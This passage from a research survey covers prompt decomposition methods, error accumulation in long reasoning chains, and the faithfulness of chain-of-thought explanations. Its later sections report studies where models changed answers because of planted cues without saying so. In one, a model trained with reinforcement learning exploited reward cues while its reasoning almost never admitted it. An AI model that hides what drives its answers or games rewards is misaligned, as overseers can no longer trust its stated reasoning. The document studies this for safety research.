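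The 2-point figure is less certain than it looks. Wu and colleagues also report a comparison whose scores are all multiples of 0.5%, consistent with a sample of 200 questions. In that comparison, replacing gpt-3.5-turbo's subquestions with Vicuna's lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 66.0% to 57.0%. When GPT-4 solved the problems, the loss was only 2 points, from 90.5% to 88.5%. Even with Vicuna's subquestions, GPT-4 scored 22.5 points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo did with its own.

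The solver in these experiments was also given the original problem, so it could ignore unhelpful subquestions and work out its own steps. Vicuna's subquestions were sometimes poor. In one problem, a copy-editor edits 1,000 sentences a week, half for publisher A and half for publisher B. The problem gives A's rate per sentence and says that B pays twice as much. Vicuna's decomposition included subquestions about what each publisher would pay for all 1,000 sentences instead of 500. A strong solver could correct for this mistake, which would make the decomposition seem less important than it was.

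The experiments therefore measure different things. Wu and colleagues show that average accuracy on GSM8K depended much more on the solver than on who wrote the subquestions. Zhou and colleagues' observation is about whether a model could solve the problems it fails if it were given correct subproblems. Connecting the two would require checking the model's subquestions on the problems it fails and counting how many are wrong. Sprague and colleagues found that working through a plan helped more than having one, which also suggests that solving matters more than decomposition.

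### Decomposition in other domains

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition prompts transfer poorly between domains. A demonstration that breaks down a word problem about apples doesn't teach the model how to break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Someone has to write a new prompt for questions of this kind. Transfer can be difficult even within mathematics, where problems that look alike may need different subproblems.

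More realistic language adds to the work. Drozdov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original method, give three reasons why the SCAN approach doesn't carry over directly to translating ordinary questions into database queries:

- **Sentences are harder to split.** Pronouns, passive verbs and nested clauses have no simple order of precedence like SCAN's.
- **One prompt can't hold all the necessary knowledge.** CFQ, a set of questions about films and the people who made them, uses more than 50 types and relations from a database. The model can't guess their names without examples.
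- **The meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence.** In SCAN, "walk twice" always means the same two actions. In CFQ, "art director" can mean a person's profession in one question and that person's role on a particular film in another. The model can't translate the phrase correctly by itself.

The revised method has the model analyse the grammar of each sentence and chooses demonstrations to match. It reached 95% on CFQ, but it needed a series of hand-written prompts for the grammatical analysis and a pool of 1,000 training examples.

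Training might make decomposition more general. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna to imitate gpt-3.5-turbo's subquestions on one dataset, kept only those that led to correct answers, and tested the result on another. They conclude that the trained model generalises well, because it did only a little worse than gpt-3.5-turbo. A comparison with Vicuna before training gives a different picture. In all of these tests, gpt-3.5-turbo solved the problems:

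| Wrote the subquestions | GSM8K accuracy (%) | DROP F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 65.13 | 55.73 |
| Vicuna, no extra training | 62.93 | 47.13 |
| Vicuna, trained on the same dataset | 67.78 | 57.97 |
| Vicuna, trained on the other dataset | 63.15 | 51.05 |

The gains from training transferred partly from word problems (GSM8K) to reading comprehension (DROP), but hardly at all in the other direction. DROP is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Training on GSM8K raised that score by 3.9 points, compared with 10.8 for training on DROP itself. Training on DROP raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.2 points, compared with 4.9 for training on GSM8K.

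A more capable model may not need separate demonstrations for each domain. In the same experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote its subquestions for GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle from one general instruction, which asked for at most three helpful subquestions and allowed it to say that a question needed none. On all three datasets, it did better with these subquestions than when it answered directly. This suggests that the need for a new prompt in every domain was partly a limit of the models of 2022. But the gain on GSM8K, from 20.3% to 65.1%, is weak evidence that decomposition itself helps, because a model that writes out subquestions and answers also benefits from working step by step.

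## Later forms of decomposition and the build-up of errors

Splitting a problem makes each step easier, but it also creates more steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. Later methods changed how the model splits a problem, or tried to catch mistakes before they affected later steps.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting $n$ steps right is then

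$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps could therefore let the model handle tasks ten times as long.

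The last-letter scores from Zhou and colleagues show how this works on a small scale. A list of $n$ words takes $n-1$ joining steps, so an accuracy of $A$ implies a success rate of $A^{1/(n-1)}$ per step. These are the implied rates in per cent:

| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 94.4 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Least-to-most | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 97.3 |

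With twelve-word lists, a gap of 7 percentage points in accuracy per step becomes a gap of 42 points in the final answers. If both methods had kept their per-step accuracy from four-word lists, chain of thought would have scored about 53% and least-to-most about 80%. They actually scored 31.8% and 74.0%, so chain of thought also became much less reliable per step as the lists grew.

This calculation is rough. The chain-of-thought prompt has the model join all the letters at once, so its "steps" are only a way of comparing the two methods. The calculation also treats every mistake as a joining mistake, although a few came from misreading a word.

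### When one mistake leads to another

Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If a model always succeeds at 999 steps and always fails at one, its average accuracy per step is 99.9%, but its chance of completing all 1,000 is zero. With the same average, it would have about a 37% chance if the steps were independent and equally hard.

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3 32B had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns with no mistakes.

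To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. This was not simply the effect of carrying a wrong total forward, because they counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had. Using a larger model did not solve the problem.

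Least-to-most prompting is exposed to the same risk, since its prompt keeps every earlier answer, right or wrong.

Reasoning models largely avoided this effect and could also carry out many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without a chain of thought, while R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

### Changing how the model splits a problem

In 2022, Drozdov and colleagues reached 95% on the film questions in CFQ with dynamic least-to-most prompting. The method parses each question into a tree of phrases, then selects 4 to 35 demonstrations whose trees cover as much of that tree as possible. It uses the same demonstrations for every subproblem, and each subproblem is itself a complete question, such as "What was produced by an art director?"

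The best earlier system, which used the full training set, scored 90.9%. On a sample of 500 questions, the dynamic method scored 94.4%, while chain of thought scored 87.2% even with the advantage of voting over 16 outputs.

In self-ask, introduced by Press and colleagues in 2022, the model chooses each subquestion after answering the one before, and continues until it can answer the original question. A search engine can answer the subquestions instead of the model. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than chain of thought on three benchmarks of questions that require combining facts.

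Press and colleagues designed it to narrow what they called the compositionality gap. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet fail when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author. The gap is the share of such failures among the questions whose parts the model can answer:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined question wrong} \mid \text{both parts right})$$

The formula for long chains does not account for this kind of error, since it assumes that a chain succeeds whenever every part succeeds. In the GPT-3 family, the gap did not shrink as models grew, because they improved faster on single facts than on questions that combine facts.

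Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks covering subjects such as books and birth years. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. It fell only from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for R1, with R1 limited to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Writing out the intermediate fact evidently helps, but reasoning models don't always combine facts they can state individually.

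In self-ask, one prompt has to show the model both how to split a question and how to answer the parts. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separates these jobs. A decomposer writes one subtask at a time and sends it to a handler. The handler can be a model with its own prompt and demonstrations, an ordinary program or a search engine. A handler can also split its subtask further.

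Suppose the task is to join the fourth letters of the words in "Herbert Alexander Simon":

1. One handler splits the name into three words.
2. Another finds the fourth letter of each word. It first has the word split into numbered letters, then looks up number 4, which gives b, x and o.
3. A third joins them into "b x o".

The demonstrations contained three words, but text-davinci-002 stayed close to 100% accuracy on inputs of four and five words. Chain of thought and an adapted least-to-most prompt both did worse, as did a single chain of thought that spelled out the whole procedure, so the model benefited from being taught each skill in a separate prompt. Using separate prompts resembles factored decomposition, in which the model answers each subquestion in a context that leaves out the original question.

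Khot and colleagues also report a gain of about 14 points on GSM8K, which came from extracting answers more reliably, not from splitting the problem. A script had often failed to find the final answer in an ordinary chain of thought, so they added a second call to the model to extract it.

### Plans without demonstrations, and splitting only on failure

Plan-and-solve prompting needs no demonstrations of decomposition. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tested it with text-davinci-003 on six arithmetic datasets:

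| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.4 |
| Plan, then solve | 72.9 |
| Plan, then solve, with detailed instructions | 76.7 |
| Auto-CoT | 75.9 |
| Manual demonstrations | 77.6 |

The detailed version also tells the model to list the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic. Planning alone added 2.5 points, so more than half of the total gain came with the extra instructions.

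A plan had limited value, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a problem will probably base its plan on that misunderstanding. With the original prompt, "Let's think step by step", the model got 46 of 100 sampled GSM8K problems wrong. It misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently in 27 of these, left out a step in 12, and miscalculated in 7.

A plan made in advance can also contain a step that turns out to be too hard. In *ADaPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) therefore had an executor model try the whole task first, in a simulated environment where it could act and see the results. Only if the executor reported that it had failed did a planner divide the task into a few subtasks. The same procedure then applied to each subtask, up to a maximum depth.

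The planner can join subtasks with AND or OR. Putting a clean mug on a desk requires finding a mug and cleaning it, but the mug may be on the countertop or in a cabinet. If two subtasks succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 p_2 \qquad\qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Adding a required step lowers the chance of success, while adding an alternative raises it.

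On TextCraft, a game about making objects from ingredients that may themselves need making, GPT-3.5 completed 52.0% of tasks with ADaPT, 27.0% with a fixed plan and 19.0% with no separate plan. It completed 15.0% when it could retry whole tasks but not split them, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. In a simulated online shop, ADaPT reached 44.0%, while the fixed plan did worse than no plan (17.0% against 32.0%). ADaPT depends on the executor correctly reporting when it has failed, and Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the real outcomes in their environments.

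### A million steps with voting

ADaPT responds only to failures that the model detects. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAKER, a system that aims to catch the others by choosing every step through a vote among the model's answers. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

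MAKER makes each move a separate subtask:

1. The prompt gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format.
4. It keeps sampling until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

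With $k = 3$, for example, the votes A, A, B, A, A settle the matter, because A leads by four to one.

To see why voting changes the arithmetic, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and a single wrong answer otherwise. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, so that it has $k$ more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The original sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Since this holds for every such pair,

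$$\frac{P(\text{right answer wins})}{P(\text{wrong answer wins})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

The chance of completing $s$ steps without an error is therefore

$$P(\text{all } s \text{ steps right}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99.9% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required, $k$ | Errors per step after voting | Chance of a perfect solution |
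|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times longer would need a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows in proportion to $\ln s$, and the total computation in proportion to $s \ln s$.

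Voting on complete solutions, as in self-consistency, would fail here because the model would almost never produce a correct one. Larger subtasks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that having each call cover $m$ steps multiplies the cost by about $p^{-(m-1)}$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy per step. At 99.9% accuracy, this factor is 2.7 for calls of 1,000 steps and about 22,000 for calls of 10,000.

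They ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and a required lead of three. It made every move correctly.

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer in one sample doesn't make the same wrong answer likely in the next. If a wrong move is the model's most likely answer in some position, more votes make that move more certain to win. In a preliminary test, the model ran twice on 10,000 positions and got none of them wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding strange responses reduced these shared errors. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, perhaps because the model's reasoning had become muddled and it kept generating text.

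The same limit would apply to the last-letter task. At 97.3% accuracy per step, requiring a lead of three would in theory raise accuracy on twelve-word lists from 74% to above 99.9%, but it would help much less if the model dropped the same letter every time.

MAKER also received its decomposition in advance. The researchers defined each move as one step, and every prompt contained a strategy that determined the right move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test execution separately from planning. Their result is strong evidence that a model can follow a known procedure for a very long time, but it doesn't show that a model could find the procedure. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on them, and they describe the results as promising.

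### Recursive language models

Recursive language models leave the splitting to the model and keep most of the text out of its context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, developed them for very long inputs, where models become less accurate as the text grows. The method works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a short description, such as the input's length and first few lines.
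2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces. The code can call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop.
3. The session stores the results in other variables and shows the model only a short part of what the code prints.
4. The model writes more code until it sets a variable that holds the final answer.

The model can create thousands of subproblems with a few lines of code, instead of writing out each one as it does in least-to-most prompting. The answers take up space in the main context only if the model reads them.

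OOLONG-Pairs tests this with questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could use code but not call another model, and 58.0 when its code could call GPT-5-mini. Access to the input through code accounted for most of the improvement, and the calls added another 14 points. The benchmark has only 20 questions, so the 14-point gain is uncertain.

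Allowing the called models to make calls of their own raised GPT-5's score further, to 76.0 at a depth of three. But Qwen3-Coder's score on a related benchmark fell from 48.0 at a depth of one to 26.0 at two. It often wrote faulty code, and each extra level gave it more opportunities to do so. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar decline with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks, but a second level lowered accuracy. Using the method for simple retrieval, where splitting the task had little benefit, also lowered accuracy. In one case, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds.

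### Can models find good decompositions?

Researchers now train some models to decide when to split a task. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) describes a model that answers simple questions directly, divides harder ones into subtasks, and states which subtasks depend on others. It learns this partly through reinforcement learning, under a limit on cost. The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) learn to open a separate context for a subproblem and return only its answer. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets both the model that assigns the subtasks and the models that carry them out adjust the arrangement as they work.

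The clearest evidence on the quality of a model's own decompositions comes from a later version of the *Recursive Language Models* paper. It tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 either answered normally, worked as a recursive language model, or did so with hints from the researchers about how to decompose the problems. These are the shares of problems solved, in per cent:

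| Problems | Normal | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the recursive method greatly improved results in logic and chess but made them much worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, the model represented each problem as a graph of subproblems, solved them in order and beat its normal score in every subject. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that finding the right subproblems can be the hard part, at least in mathematics and computer science. Some of the gain in logic and chess probably came from the model being able to run code, which the normal condition did not allow in the same way.

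Demonstrations may still help models split problems into parts, even though they add little to strong models' performance on ordinary mathematics. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab put examples of recursive solutions in GPT-5's prompt, its first attempt at splitting a problem and its final accuracy both improved, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

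## Whether the written reasoning reports what changed the answer

A model can write sound steps and a correct answer without having used those steps to reach it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly calculated the sum and partly used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, however, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying.

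The model gave that explanation after its answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. The chain of thought may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, since a model can give a faithful account of the mistake behind a wrong answer or an invented justification for a right one.

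Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they don't know how the model reached its answer. Checking whether explanations lead people to better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, although the highlighting shows nothing about how the model made them.

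Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important influence, and the logic must be sound. The last condition fits awkwardly with faithfulness because, as they partly concede, a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Tests that alter the reasoning address the first two conditions, and the hint test addresses the third.

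Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It labelled 21.7% of them as relying on the written reasoning, either to explain how the model worked or as a safeguard.

### How the hint test works

The hint test adds a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the model mentions the cue when it changes its answer to match. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

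1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a cue.
2. It answers the same question with a cue for a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. The researcher keeps the question only if the model switched from another answer to the cued one.
4. A classifier, usually another language model, decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

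The result is a rate:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{switched to the cued answer and acknowledged the cue}}{\text{switched to the cued answer}}$$

Most papers call this the faithfulness rate, but "mention rate" is closer to what it measures.

Suppose that a model answers 400 questions with four options each, with these invented results:

| What the model did when it saw the cue | Questions |
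|---|---|
| Gave the cued answer, as it had without the cue | 40 |
| Switched to the cued answer | 100 |
| Switched to some other answer | 10 |
| Kept an answer that differed from the cue | 250 |

The mention rate covers only the 100 questions where the model switched to the cued answer. If the model acknowledged the cue in 30 of them, the rate is 30%. The other 300 questions provide no evidence about whether the model reports the cue's influence, because the cue didn't visibly change the answers.

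In the ten other switches, the model chose an answer that was neither its original one nor the cued one. Each question had two such options, so the model switched to each about five times by chance. About five of the 100 switches to the cued answer may therefore also have happened by chance, with no influence from the cue to acknowledge. Leaving them out would raise the acknowledgement rate from 30% to 30/95, or about 32%. The correction is small here, but it would be large for a model that seldom follows cues.

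The choice of cue also affects how many questions are usable. In one experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model switched to the cued answer on 58 of 100 questions, had already given that answer on 37, and gave a different answer despite the cue on five.

### Demonstrations whose answer is always (A)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one cue, they arranged the options so that the correct answer to every demonstration was (A), then asked a new question. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) for the new question too. Barez and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the pattern, and that cues toward wrong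 answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

This matters for any method that selects demonstrations, because a set of correct, well-explained demonstrations can still push the model towards an answer for a reason that does not appear in its reasoning. This could happen by accident in Auto-CoT, which used six demonstrations for the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA and chose them without regard to their answers. If both answers were equally common, all six would have the same answer in $2 \times (1/2)^6$ of prompts, or about 3%.

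Chua and colleagues, who included Turpin, tested more cues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. The increase was 52 points when a black square marked that answer in the new question and the correct option in each demonstration. The researchers then read 1,040 answers that followed a cue, from the original model and two fine-tuned versions. The models never acknowledged most types of cue, including the black squares. The original model acknowledged a user's suggestion in 4% of cases.

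Even a close reading of a single answer would often not reveal that a cue had changed it. In one example, GPT-3.5 argued that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When given a cue for a different option, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. Each argument looks reasonable alone, and only comparing them shows that the cue determined which one the model gave. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that many failures of language models are visible only in comparisons like this.

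### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so they have more room to mention a cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them on MMLU and GPQA questions with six types of cue. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

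Reasoning that left out the cue was, if anything, longer than reasoning that included it. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a cue. The model learned to exploit the cue, but its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, using 498 questions and six types of cue in 41,832 runs. The main results exclude the cue that reordered the options because it changed only 186 answers. The other five changed 10,276. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

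Model size explained little of this variation. Newer models did better than older ones in the two families where Young could compare them. DeepSeek rose from 74.8% to 89.9%, and Qwen from 56.3% to 68.3%.

The figures of 39% and 74.8% do not show that R1 improved between the two experiments. Young's cues were more explicit, and the cue about a stolen answer key told the model to use the information, which made a mention more likely. The version of R1 and the classifier's instructions may also have differed.

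Young shows how much the classifier matters in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). It compares Claude Sonnet 4 with a pipeline that first searches for keywords, such as "professor suggested", and passes the remaining cases to three other language models. Both judged the same reasoning:

| Cue for option B | Switched answers | Pipeline (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
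|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Tags in the prompt list B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The overall gap is 12.9 points, but it reaches 30.6 points for one model and 43.4 for the professor cue. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve with the pipeline and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. (A third classifier, which used keywords alone, has an overall rate of 74.4% in the paper, but its rates for the five cues imply about 82%.)

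Most of the disagreement between the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 about the professor comes from responses that mention the professor's suggestion of B, work through the problem, and also arrive at B. The pipeline counts such a response as an acknowledgement because the professor appears in the text, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the response presents its own analysis as the reason for the answer.

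Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for measuring faithfulness. The model gave a different answer when it didn't see the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. The mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that an outside opinion was present. The judge's instructions in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) improve on a yes-or-no question by adding a separate category for cues that the model used only to check an answer it had already reached.

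A user who sees only the final response misses most of the acknowledgements. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so there was little need to discuss the cue in a short final response.

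### Contradictory answers without a cue

Experiments with artificial cues don't show whether anything similar happens with ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this by asking questions in two opposite forms. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrongly answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

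They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

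GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, or about 650 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates aren't comparable with the 39% and 25% mention rates from the hint test, because they are shares of all pairs, most of which were easy for the model. The mention rates cover only questions where a cue changed the answer.

Ambiguous questions inflated the rates in earlier versions of the paper, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after Arcuschin and colleagues removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could be defended. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is higher than the best models' rates, so a few pairs are weak evidence that those models are unfaithful at all.

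A hidden preference is also hard to distinguish from bad memory. A model might give a film two different release dates because the wording of each question led it to recall a different date. Its reasoning would then accurately report a faulty recollection. In the models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, a median of 52% of those pairs involved inconsistent facts alone. The 18% where the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat, are better evidence of a hidden preference. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the preference for yes or no in the models' internal representations before the reasoning began.

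They found another kind of gap in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every $n \geq 2$. The answer, $n = 1$, is right, but the text contains no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. The claim is misleading, but the jump from one failed attempt to the answer may still reflect how the model reached it, since it could have guessed.

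### What silence about a cue can mean

A hint test counts only questions where the model's answer switched to match the cue. Apart from chance switches, the cue affected those answers, whether or not the model treated it as a reason. So if the written reasoning leaves the cue out, the model treating it as irrelevant can't fully explain the omission. But the omission doesn't show how the cue affected the answer.

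The model may settle on the cued answer immediately and then write a justification for it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes another possibility, that the cue slightly biases each choice the model makes as it writes, such as which fact to bring up next. In that case, the written steps would produce the answer, but the model would have written different steps without the cue.

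*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) offers some support for gradual influence. It tracks how a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 moves toward the cued answer in reasoning that never mentions the cue. When the cue looked like medical evidence, the probability of the cued answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When the cue simply gave an answer, it reached 50% about 72% of the way through. The experiment had no matching reasoning without a cue, so the later rise may partly reflect how a model ordinarily commits to an answer.

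Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a cue that affected the answer is often just incomplete. A short text can't list everything that influenced a network's computation, so leaving out a cue doesn't make the rest false. They found that reasoning written with a cue in the prompt could raise the probability of the cued answer even when neither the prompt nor the reasoning contained the cue. The text itself therefore contributed to the answer.

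They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would acknowledge the cue. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's suggestion, this reached almost 90% with 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can report the cue but often leaves it out. However, if a model acknowledges a cue in a share $r$ of its responses to every question, then

$$P(\text{at least one of 16}) = 1 - (1-r)^{16}$$

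which is already about 0.9 when $r$ is 13%. A person who reads one response would still miss the cue most of the time. The two other small models stayed below 50%, and for black squares in the demonstrations, extra samples hardly helped any of the three. Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising acknowledgements, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

Lack of space does not convincingly explain why the written reasoning omits the cue either, because Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning was longer when the model left it out. Still, the distinction is useful because an incomplete account can contain true and relevant steps. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for measuring degrees of faithfulness, since a counterexample can be found for almost any explanation method.

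Even when the written reasoning mentions a hint, its other steps may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to get the 0.8. If the model had also thanked the user for the hint, a lenient classifier would have counted the whole derivation as faithful.

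### Easy cues and hard problems

A model can copy a letter from the prompt without writing anything down, so these cues test written reasoning where the model needs it least. Consistent with this concern, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that adding a cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even on questions where the model would have given the same answer without the cue. The number hardly changed on the five questions where the model resisted the cue, but five is too few to prove much.

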